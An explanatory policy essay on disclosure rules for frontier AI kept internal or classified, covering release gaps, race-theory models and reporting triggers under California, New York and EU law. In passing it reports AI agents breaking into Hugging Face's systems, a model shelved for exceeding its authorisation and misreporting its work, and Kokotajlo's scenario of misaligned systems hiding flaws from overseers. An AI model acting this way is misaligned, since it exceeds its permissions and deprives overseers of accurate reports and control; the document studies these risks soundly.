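# Disclosure rules for frontier AI capabilities developed in secret, including classified programmes

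## What developers and governments keep secret, and for how long

A disclosure rule for frontier AI requires the developer of a very capable AI system to tell someone outside the organisation that the system exists and what it can do. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest current capability, and they come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies use their newest models internally before outsiders hear of them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that this period usually lasts weeks or months, and that California, New York and the European Union have all written rules that touch on internal use. A government can also classify its own AI systems or order a company to keep one secret, in which case no product launch will reveal the system.

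### From training run to release

Engineers pretrain a frontier model by passing an enormous body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the network predicts the data well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it usable as an assistant, partly by having people compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer.

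Developers save copies of a model during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model) describes snapshots from several points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A model is therefore a family of versions, some with fewer safeguards than the one outsiders eventually use, and it has no single completion date.

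Throughout this time, testers look for capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability. A model can have a capability that nobody has measured, and finding it takes effort. Testers rewrite their prompts after each failure, give the model search tools and code, and switch to the version without safeguards so that refusals do not hide what it can do. This work is called elicitation, and it can miss capabilities, so a developer may fail to disclose a capability because it does not know the model has it. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model.

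*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, places this stage between research and external deployment. During research, models run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use them for practical work, and during external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

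The public usually learns of a model when it is deployed externally, but a few outsiders get access earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external testers, including government bodies, and used their results in its risk assessment. Everyone else had to wait until Anthropic published the system card.

Disclosure here means telling a regulator, a restricted group or the public that a capability exists and what it is. Release means letting people outside the developer use the model. A company can do either without the other. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card and said in it that the model would not be generally available, the first time it had published a card without a general release. It gave access only to partners who maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity. In February 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot but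 did not confirm which model the chatbot used until five weeks later.

### How the model inside differs from the model outside

Stix and colleagues expect internal models to differ from released ones in their safeguards, in who or what can access them, and in the work they do. In 2025, they conceded that no public evidence showed whether companies scrutinised their internal systems less than their released ones. Documents from 2026 provide some of the missing information.

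Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Before widespread internal use, it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) for the first time, because it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions.

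Companies' internal use of AI models causes concern because of the access those models can have. Customers usually reach a model through a narrow commercial interface, but inside the company it may work directly on code, data and computing clusters, and both people and other AI systems may use it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

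The difference that matters most for disclosure is that companies also use their unreleased models to build the next ones. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a firm that can automate some of their work pulls further ahead of firms that cannot. Anthropic's threshold for this capability is compressing two years of AI progress into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has deployed externally to reach "High" for AI self-improvement on its own scale, and notes that OpenAI had also been using the model internally. Such a capability can take effect long before release, so anyone who judges the state of the art by the models on sale will underestimate it, and by more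 as internal models speed up the development of their successors.

### Why they keep quiet

Developers keep much of what they know secret for commercial reasons. A training method, a test score or the fact that an approach works can help a rival, and the law protects such information as a trade secret for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Stix and colleagues think the incentive for secrecy grows as models become more capable, because a company whose model can do the work of AI researchers may gain more by using it privately than by selling it, and may therefore cut back on external deployment.

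A developer may also hold a model back because it fears what others would do with it, or what the model itself would do. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer at first kept from the public entirely, and thinks the fear is far better founded this time. GPT-2 turned out harmless, whereas Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, though its published safety policy did not require it to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*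 (2026). The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

Developers who withhold a capability for safety reasons mostly restrict its release, and they can still disclose a lot about it frankly, as Anthropic did. Commercial secrecy extends to the existence of the capability itself. In practice the motives mix, as when OpenAI announced GPT-4 but declined to describe the model's size or training, citing both competition and safety.

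State secrecy differs legally from a company's own secrecy, which the company can drop whenever it likes. Governments restrict classified information to people with clearance and a need to know, and an employee who leaks it may go to prison. A government can order a private developer to keep its work secret, as patent law already lets it do with inventors. It can also run the programme itself, and armed forces and intelligence agencies already use AI on classified networks. Even the rules can be secret. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

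The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, writes that officials kept the project secret from Congress, which was meant to oversee it, partly because they feared Congress would cut off funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

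Outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a capability secret to protect its lead, to prevent misuse or to comply with a government order. They also can't date a classified programme until the government admits to it, so the recorded gaps between development and disclosure all come from companies.

### The gaps on record

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023, so for about seven months the public underestimated the state of the art.

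By 2025 people at the company spoke of such gaps as normal. That summer OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. One of its researchers wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The researcher was evidently Noam Brown, since The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* attributes other lines of the post to him. Brown presented the Olympiad result as an exception, so new that it had surprised many of his colleagues. Although OpenAI disclosed the result quickly, his colleague Wei said it did not plan to release that model or a similar one in the coming months.

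The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic made the first early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026 and published the card on 7 April, 42 days later. The true gap is longer by an unknown amount, because signs of unusual strength had already appeared during training and prompted the 24-hour review.

OpenAI published results from its mathematics model while the model was still being trained. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the start of training to 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, open questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They set groups of coordinating agents, all running on the new model, to work on every problem still open. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can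 break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. On 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof that the equations can break down in this way. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI published on 8 September, eleven days after training began and three days after the proof.

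OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the middle of that period; the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. By its own account, OpenAI was already training and using a "significantly more capable" model, so its new flagship was not at the frontier even on the day of release.

OpenAI published the model's work but disclosed very little about the model itself, which the public could not use, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted. Later in September, the company claimed to have solved more than 100 further open problems without saying which. Mathematicians complained, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of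 math problems solved by its unreleased model* presents the release as a follow-up to the Navier–Stokes claim. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model to get these results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had a machine-checkable version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

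OpenAI added estimates of the computing power used and some summaries of the model's reasoning. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, and gave no release date. Mathematicians can learn a great deal from the archive about one of the model's abilities, but the archive doesn't show how well the model breaks into computers, what safeguards it has, or what the company's staff use it for.

Such previews had become a habit by then. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), from 20 February, contains an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. The ten advances themselves came from "an internal version of Astra, our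 next major model", which Willison (2026) quoted on 1 August, about a month before customers got Astra. He also complained that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried without success. In October OpenAI reported how many it had attempted, but in each of these cases the developer alone decided which ability to show and when.

In his AI Futures Project essay of April 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that a frontier capability usually exists for roughly three to nine months before its public announcement. He called this a guess and offered no data for it. GPT-4's gap of seven months falls within that range, but the gaps for Mythos Preview (six weeks) and the mathematics model (days or weeks) were much shorter.

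The known cases do not establish that gaps are shrinking, because the gaps are measured from different events: the end of training for GPT-4, first internal use for Mythos Preview, and the first day of training for the mathematics model. The record also includes only capabilities that companies eventually chose to disclose. Omitting those still secret biases the sample towards short gaps. Kokotajlo, who thinks secret development is unsafe and unethical, expects the leaders of the most advanced projects to keep quiet for longer than they do now. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to stay inside their companies, possibly for as long as they are in use. Systems kept internal for that long would have no announcement date to measure to.

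## What disclosure gains and what it costs

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project is about the secret training of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its developer to conceal it for months while using it to build stronger systems. He thinks the most likely result is superhuman systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, while the few people in charge believe the systems are safe.

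### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo expects the leaders to want secrecy because they will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and enemies at home or abroad who might get the project shut down. AGI would also make concealment easier, since a company whose AI does much of the research can share the secret with fewer people.

Developers have reasons to disclose what their systems can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness helps a project recruit, because researchers like to publish, and lets it show off its achievements. OpenAI's 2026 mathematics announcements fit that description, though they covered only one ability.

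If the secret holds, a few dozen people will have to judge whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials will read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House for protection, since a president who already knows will regard a whistleblower as a traitor. He expects the White House to admit few outside experts, because any of them might leak.

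Frontier companies in 2026 are less closed than that, since they let some outsiders test unreleased models. But these testers do not control what they may publish. The post *total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, must justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public.

Small groups make mistakes, and Kokotajlo worries most about alignment failures in which the system tries to stop its developer from noticing and repairing the problem. One such failure could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access. Bostrom gave a reason to think outsiders would help here in particular. Tests soon correct a developer that overrates its system's capabilities, but the developer gets much less objective feedback about safety, so optimism can distort its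 judgement of safety for longer. The physicists who feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere correctly settled the matter among themselves, but they could calculate from the laws of physics. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has equivalent laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire.

Even an aligned system would give its controllers unprecedented power. They could tell it to help them take over the government, or ask it how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project essay doubted that openness would prevent this, arguing that the power lies with whoever sets the system's goals and that a government that learns of the system can seize it. Bostrom also expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, since officials would see when and where to step in. Disclosure could therefore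 move power from a company to a president without spreading it more widely, but it would still give legislators, courts and the press a chance to object in time.

Kokotajlo also thinks secrecy leaves the wrong people uninformed. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to learn of an American AGI project by spying and hacking, as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project. But rivals sometimes misjudged each other's progress during the Cold War. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans discovered that it had four, while they had forty. AI companies may be easier to spy on than Soviet missile bases were, but the Manhattan Project alone doesn't show that rival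 states usually know how their progress compares.

### What Kokotajlo would require

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks the race is largely under way already, and that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announces. A serious slowdown would take international coordination. He had also put too much faith in getting good people to AGI first, and now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

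Kokotajlo wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Company commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break quietly. Once a developer's models reached set scores on chosen benchmarks, it would publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems are not endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without the company vetting their criticism. Kokotajlo also recommends the transparency proposals he made with the policy analyst Dean Ball in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency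 in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

Kokotajlo expects these measures to bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the study of safety cases and of the models themselves. Most of that gain would come from the researchers' access, which is closer to a limited release than to disclosure. If a rule made companies publish only their scores, outsiders would learn that they had something to worry about but would have little to study. Kokotajlo is more confident in his argument than in any particular set of policies.

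### Do rivals already race at full speed?

If publicity makes rivals cut corners, it could do more harm than the extra scrutiny prevents. Kokotajlo's answer to this objection depends on his claim that rivals are already moving as fast as they can.

The space race suggests that revealing a capability can speed up a rival's work. Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave the speed of his own programme a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, his government pushed its delayed project forward and had the first American satellite in orbit within four months. The atomic bomb offers mixed evidence on whether knowing that a rival is behind slows a programme. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would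 fail to build one, yet the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

AI companies respond to news as well. The rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems changed what OpenAI did with a model and computers it already had. Companies also still take some precautions that they could drop. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, neither of which a developer already racing as hard as it could would have done. Kokotajlo's claim is too strong, though he may be right that one more announcement adds only a little pressure.

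Another commenter on the AI Futures Project essay argued that American companies racing one another probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo's measures could therefore speed up the laggards by pointing them to the right line of research and helping them attract investment. Laggards could also train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A reply held that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already, while the wider public lacks a credible source and can dismiss the same information as hype. On this view, the effect on safety depends on whether companies would spend more on it if their rivals were further behind.

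### A race in which knowledge raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that question mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

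A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level, s, under three conditions. The results for two teams follow, with s capped at 1.

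- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e). Strong teams expect to win and can afford to be careful, so the danger comes from weak ones.
- If capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the other team.

The last formula follows from the laggard's choice. To overtake, the laggard must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any more cautious, overtaking would be worthwhile.

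Suppose that µ is 2, e is 1, and the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. Now suppose the weaker team's capability is 0.4. The leader still chooses 0.75 if capabilities are private, but if they are public, it sees that it is 1.1 ahead and can be completely safe. Making capabilities public therefore increases the risk unless the leader is far enough ahead.

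The overall risk is the average risk across all possible random draws of capabilities. The table shows this average for two settings, calculated from the formulas.

| What the two teams know | Risk when µ = 2, e = 1 | Risk when µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues showed that this always holds in their model. But no disclosure rule can produce ignorance, because a developer that tests its models knows roughly what they can do. A rule moves developers from the second row towards the third, which raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, where enmity is milder and capability matters less relative to corner-cutting. So publicity is sometimes safer, even in the model that critics of openness can most readily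 cite.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped that assumption for a race between two states, because research involves luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. Take two evenly matched states, one of which gives up a tenth of full safety to gain a lead of 0.1. When m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only about 52%. When m is 6 it rises to 65%, and when m is 20 to 88%.

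In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. As m falls, luck matters more and cutting corners on safety does less to help a state win. Evenly matched states that can see each other's position quickly become more careful. States that know only their own position adjust more slowly, and weak states that have cut corners now sometimes win.

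Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's history, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939–40, but by 1942 they had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when a bomb would be ready. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype over language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. By their criterion, frontier AI now looks more decisive than they supposed, since each new model largely iterates on the last. But companies have kept overtaking one another without any of them winning outright, and they have less reason to gamble everything on one lead if the race has no end.

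Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one case in which secrecy seems to have kept the peace. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Other governments were suspicious but did not realise how far the programme had got, and no rival started a race in response. In the missile race of the 1950s, by contrast, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about an arsenal he did not have, hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, they built more than a thousand missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the real Soviet arsenal might have prevented this. They picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't confirm it. But both models assume that public information is true and that rivals believe it, and Khrushchev's failure shows why that assumption matters. A company's unaudited claims may frighten its competitors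 without showing them how far ahead or behind they are.

In both basic models, it is also the case that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the danger rose under all three information conditions, because each state bore less of the consequences of its own carelessness. That version fits AI better, since a developer can cause harm before it has won the race, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

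### Capabilities, code and safety methods

A company can publish what its system can do without publishing how to build it, and Bostrom judged the two quite differently. When developers share code and scientific results, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them then reach the frontier together, and the leader can no longer pause without being overtaken. If making a finished system safe took another six months, a less careful team could take the lead in the meantime. The same could happen if the leader used a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Sharing code corresponds roughly to a smaller µ in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which raises the risk whatever the teams know about each other.

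He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a policy based on that distinction. Developers would keep capability work private and publish their alignment methods, accepting that this will sometimes reveal a little about capabilities.

Bostrom found that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public to prepare, supervise and forecast risks, but it may intensify the race. He added that better planning requires knowing what projects can do and what they intend, not the technical details. That favours a rule confined to capabilities, though such disclosures can also reveal technical information. A test score can show rivals that a line of research works, and a safety case may have to explain how the system operates. Of Kokotajlo's measures,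 published scores reveal the least about method, and researcher access probably reveals the most because it allows distillation.

### What attackers learn

Someone who learns that an AI system can find unknown flaws in every major operating system also learns that such a system is worth building or stealing. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner through disclosure, but he thinks company leaders and the White House will exaggerate this drawback. He argues that the main foreign adversaries will already know through spying, and that a safety case would not help them race faster.

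That reply applies to states with strong intelligence services, but not to criminals and terrorists, who have no spies inside AI companies. They can't train frontier models either, so knowing only that a capability exists is of little use to them until they can get a comparable model. Defenders can use that knowledge immediately. Anthropic's partners, who also had access to Mythos Preview, could start repairs before attackers had an equivalent tool. Disclosing details is riskier, because a working exploit, or the prompts that produced it, could help an attacker immediately.

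Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers pose a different risk, because some might misuse the models. The commenter who asked about American rivals also pointed out that companies don't share versions without safeguards even with academics. Readers then suggested monitoring every user, limiting how much each could do, and having people check about one transcript in a thousand, though one reader still worried about biology.

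A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the companies that guard their information best may also spend the most on safety. Compulsory transparency would then take the most information from careful developers and give it to reckless ones. The commenter did not consider this objection decisive and thought more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce it at 2% to 20%.

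### Telling only a regulator, or telling the public later

In both race models, the teams either learn each other's capabilities before they choose their safety levels or never learn them. Neither model covers a confidential filing, in which a government agency learns a developer's capabilities but its rivals do not. Stix and colleagues propose something similar, with companies sharing information about internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. If the agency keeps the filing secret, the developers still know only their own capabilities, and in the first setting of the table the risk stays at 33% instead of rising to 42%, as it would with publicity. An agency could also set a minimum level of safety, which no competitor can do. If it could hold both teams to full safety, neither could gain by reducing safety, the more capable team would still win, and the risk in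 the model would fall to zero. But the agency would have to be able to check compliance, and any visible intervention would give rivals a hint about a developer's capabilities. A filing that only officials read also leaves a small group to judge safety, which was Kokotajlo's original complaint.

Disclosure that comes after rivals have settled their precautions can't lead them to cut those precautions. It can still influence their next round of decisions, because an old result is some evidence of the developer's current strength. Outside scrutiny becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, especially when the developer is using the undisclosed system to build its successor. In that case, a delay long enough to reduce competitive pressure could leave outsiders examining a system that the developer had already replaced.

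## When the duty to report begins

A reporting deadline has to run from a specific event. That could be when the developer has used a set amount of computing power, finishes training, starts using the model internally, sees it pass a capability test, gives it a share of the research work, or releases it to customers. The amount of computing power used is a poor guide to what the model can do, and the developer may never release the model.

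### A compute threshold

Lawmakers measure training compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and pass the threshold after about 29 days. The company can work out that date before training starts, so a duty to report could begin before anyone has used the model, and the trigger doesn't depend on how well the company tests.

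Training compute only loosely measures what a model can do, though. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as an imperfect proxy because better algorithms let later models match today's frontier with less training. The count also leaves out compute used to run the model, so the agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have added nothing to the model's training total.

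A developer could try to stay under the computing threshold by splitting the work, training a base model in one run and improving it in another. SB 53 and RAISE both prevent this by adding the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original run. Neither clearly counts the computing power used to train the stronger model in distillation, so distillation may still be a way to avoid the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify.

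### The end of training

GPT-4's seven-month gap is measured from the end of training. If the duty to report began at that point, the developer would have a finished model to describe, but it would also control the date. A company could postpone reporting indefinitely by continuing to refine the model, while its staff used saved copies. OpenAI's mathematics model produced its proof during training, so such a duty would have begun after the public already had the result.

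Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that companies have less reason to keep internal models fixed than commercial ones, because customers want stable versions. Engineers can tune an internal model on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and copy it into variants that each develop separately. None of the laws described below starts a duty at the end of training, and it is hard to see how one could without a definition that developers' methods would soon make obsolete.

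### First internal use

A duty to report would best address the concern about secret systems if it began with internal use, because that is when an undisclosed model starts to affect the world. ARI would define "deployment" to cover a developer's own use as well as its customers'.

Use of a model grows gradually. A researcher tries it on one task, colleagues begin to rely on it, and somebody gives it permission to change code. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment in this sequence that clearly counts as deployment. The same work can also be both development and use, as when a model writes software for training its successor. A company that wants to avoid triggering the duty to report can therefore keep calling its model a research project or limit access to a small group. Even a small group can use a model heavily if AI agents do the work.

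The duty to report could begin at a review companies already conduct, such as OpenAI's safety review before internal deployment or Anthropic's 24-hour review. A cruder rule could use access logs and start the duty when anyone outside the team training the model first gets access to it.

Even a well-drafted version would miss harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

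### A capability score, and the elicitation problem

Under a score trigger, the duty begins when a model reaches a set score on a chosen test, at whatever stage that happens. Kokotajlo's publication scheme works this way, as does Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified cyber threshold. Such a rule would apply to small, capable models but not to large, unremarkable ones.

A test score depends on the testers as well as the model. If a model can carry out a certain attack once in every hundred independent attempts, testers who make 20 attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while testers who make 1,000 are almost certain to. Better prompts and tools can also raise the success rate, so a model that fell short of a threshold in January may pass it in June without further training. In that case, the model already had the capability in January, and theft or an employee's carelessness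 could have exposed it before anyone measured it. Without the rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI might not have known for some time what its mathematics model could do.

In practice, the duty could run from the day the developer knew of the capability or the day it should have known, because no one can observe the day the capability came into existence. New York's rule on safety incidents uses both, giving a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. California counts from "discovering" the incident. If New York's wording were applied to capabilities, a developer could not wait for a final test report when early results had already made it fairly plain that the capability existed.

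A trigger based on test scores would not make anyone run the tests. Any trigger based on knowledge gives developers a reason to stay ignorant, and they can easily do so by stopping after a few attempts, testing the version that refuses dangerous requests, or choosing a test the model is bad at. A score trigger therefore needs a separate duty to test, set off by some other event. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes such a duty. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must evaluate a model again when the computing power used to train or run it, or its "affordances" (the tools and permissions it has), pass certain thresholds. Developers still set their own risk tiers, and any score trigger would miss a capability that no one thought to test for.

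### The share of research done by AI

ARI proposes a reporting trigger for the automation of AI research, the capability that most worried Stix and colleagues. Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how much of its research AI was doing. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. ARI modelled these reports on the quarterly 10-Q and the event-driven 8-K that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

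ARI gives this capability its own filings partly because automated research could speed up progress in every other dangerous field and outpace the regulator's reviews. Human oversight also shrinks as automation grows. Researchers disagree about whether progress would accelerate or stall once AI improves AI, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle this have an incentive to keep it private.

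The result depends heavily on what the company counts. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A company could report that figure while its staff still chose every experiment. ARI would rely mainly on auditable measures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, and treat a company's own estimates of researcher hours saved as a supplement. Shares can also mislead. If autonomous work grows from 30 of 100 units of compute to 60 of 240, the amount has doubled but the share has fallen from 30% to 25%.

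A developer could avoid reporting by having an employee approve each step, so that the work no longer counts as autonomous. ARI would therefore have companies report what fraction of the output a human had examined. But no measure of research automation would detect a model that was dangerous in biology if the company's own researchers hardly used it.

### Release

Most disclosure rules start the duty to report at release, because release usually has a date, outsiders can see it, and the developer wants it to happen. In California and New York, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access primarily for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so a company can give outside testers access without starting the duty.

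If a report is due only at release, a developer can avoid it by not releasing the model. The developer can still profit from the model's work, because publishing a model's output does not make the model itself available. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in this way. A government can also delay the report by blocking the release. ARI asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified.

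### American state law on unreleased models

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That amendment aligned the act's compute and revenue thresholds with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The table lists the main filings and the two in EU law.

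| Filing | What starts the duty | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at release |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | The calendar | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
| New York: summary of risk from internal use | The calendar | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
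| California: critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York: critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| New York: disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years or after a material change |
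| EU: notification of a high-compute model | Reaching 10²⁵ operations, or knowing that the model will | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU: Model Report | Placing the model on the market | AI Office of the Commission | On placing the model on the market |

In both states, an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

The summary of risk from internal use is the only regular American filing that covers unreleased models. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models, but a later amendment listed by the California State Assembly replaced publication with confidential summaries. Developers submit these summaries through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

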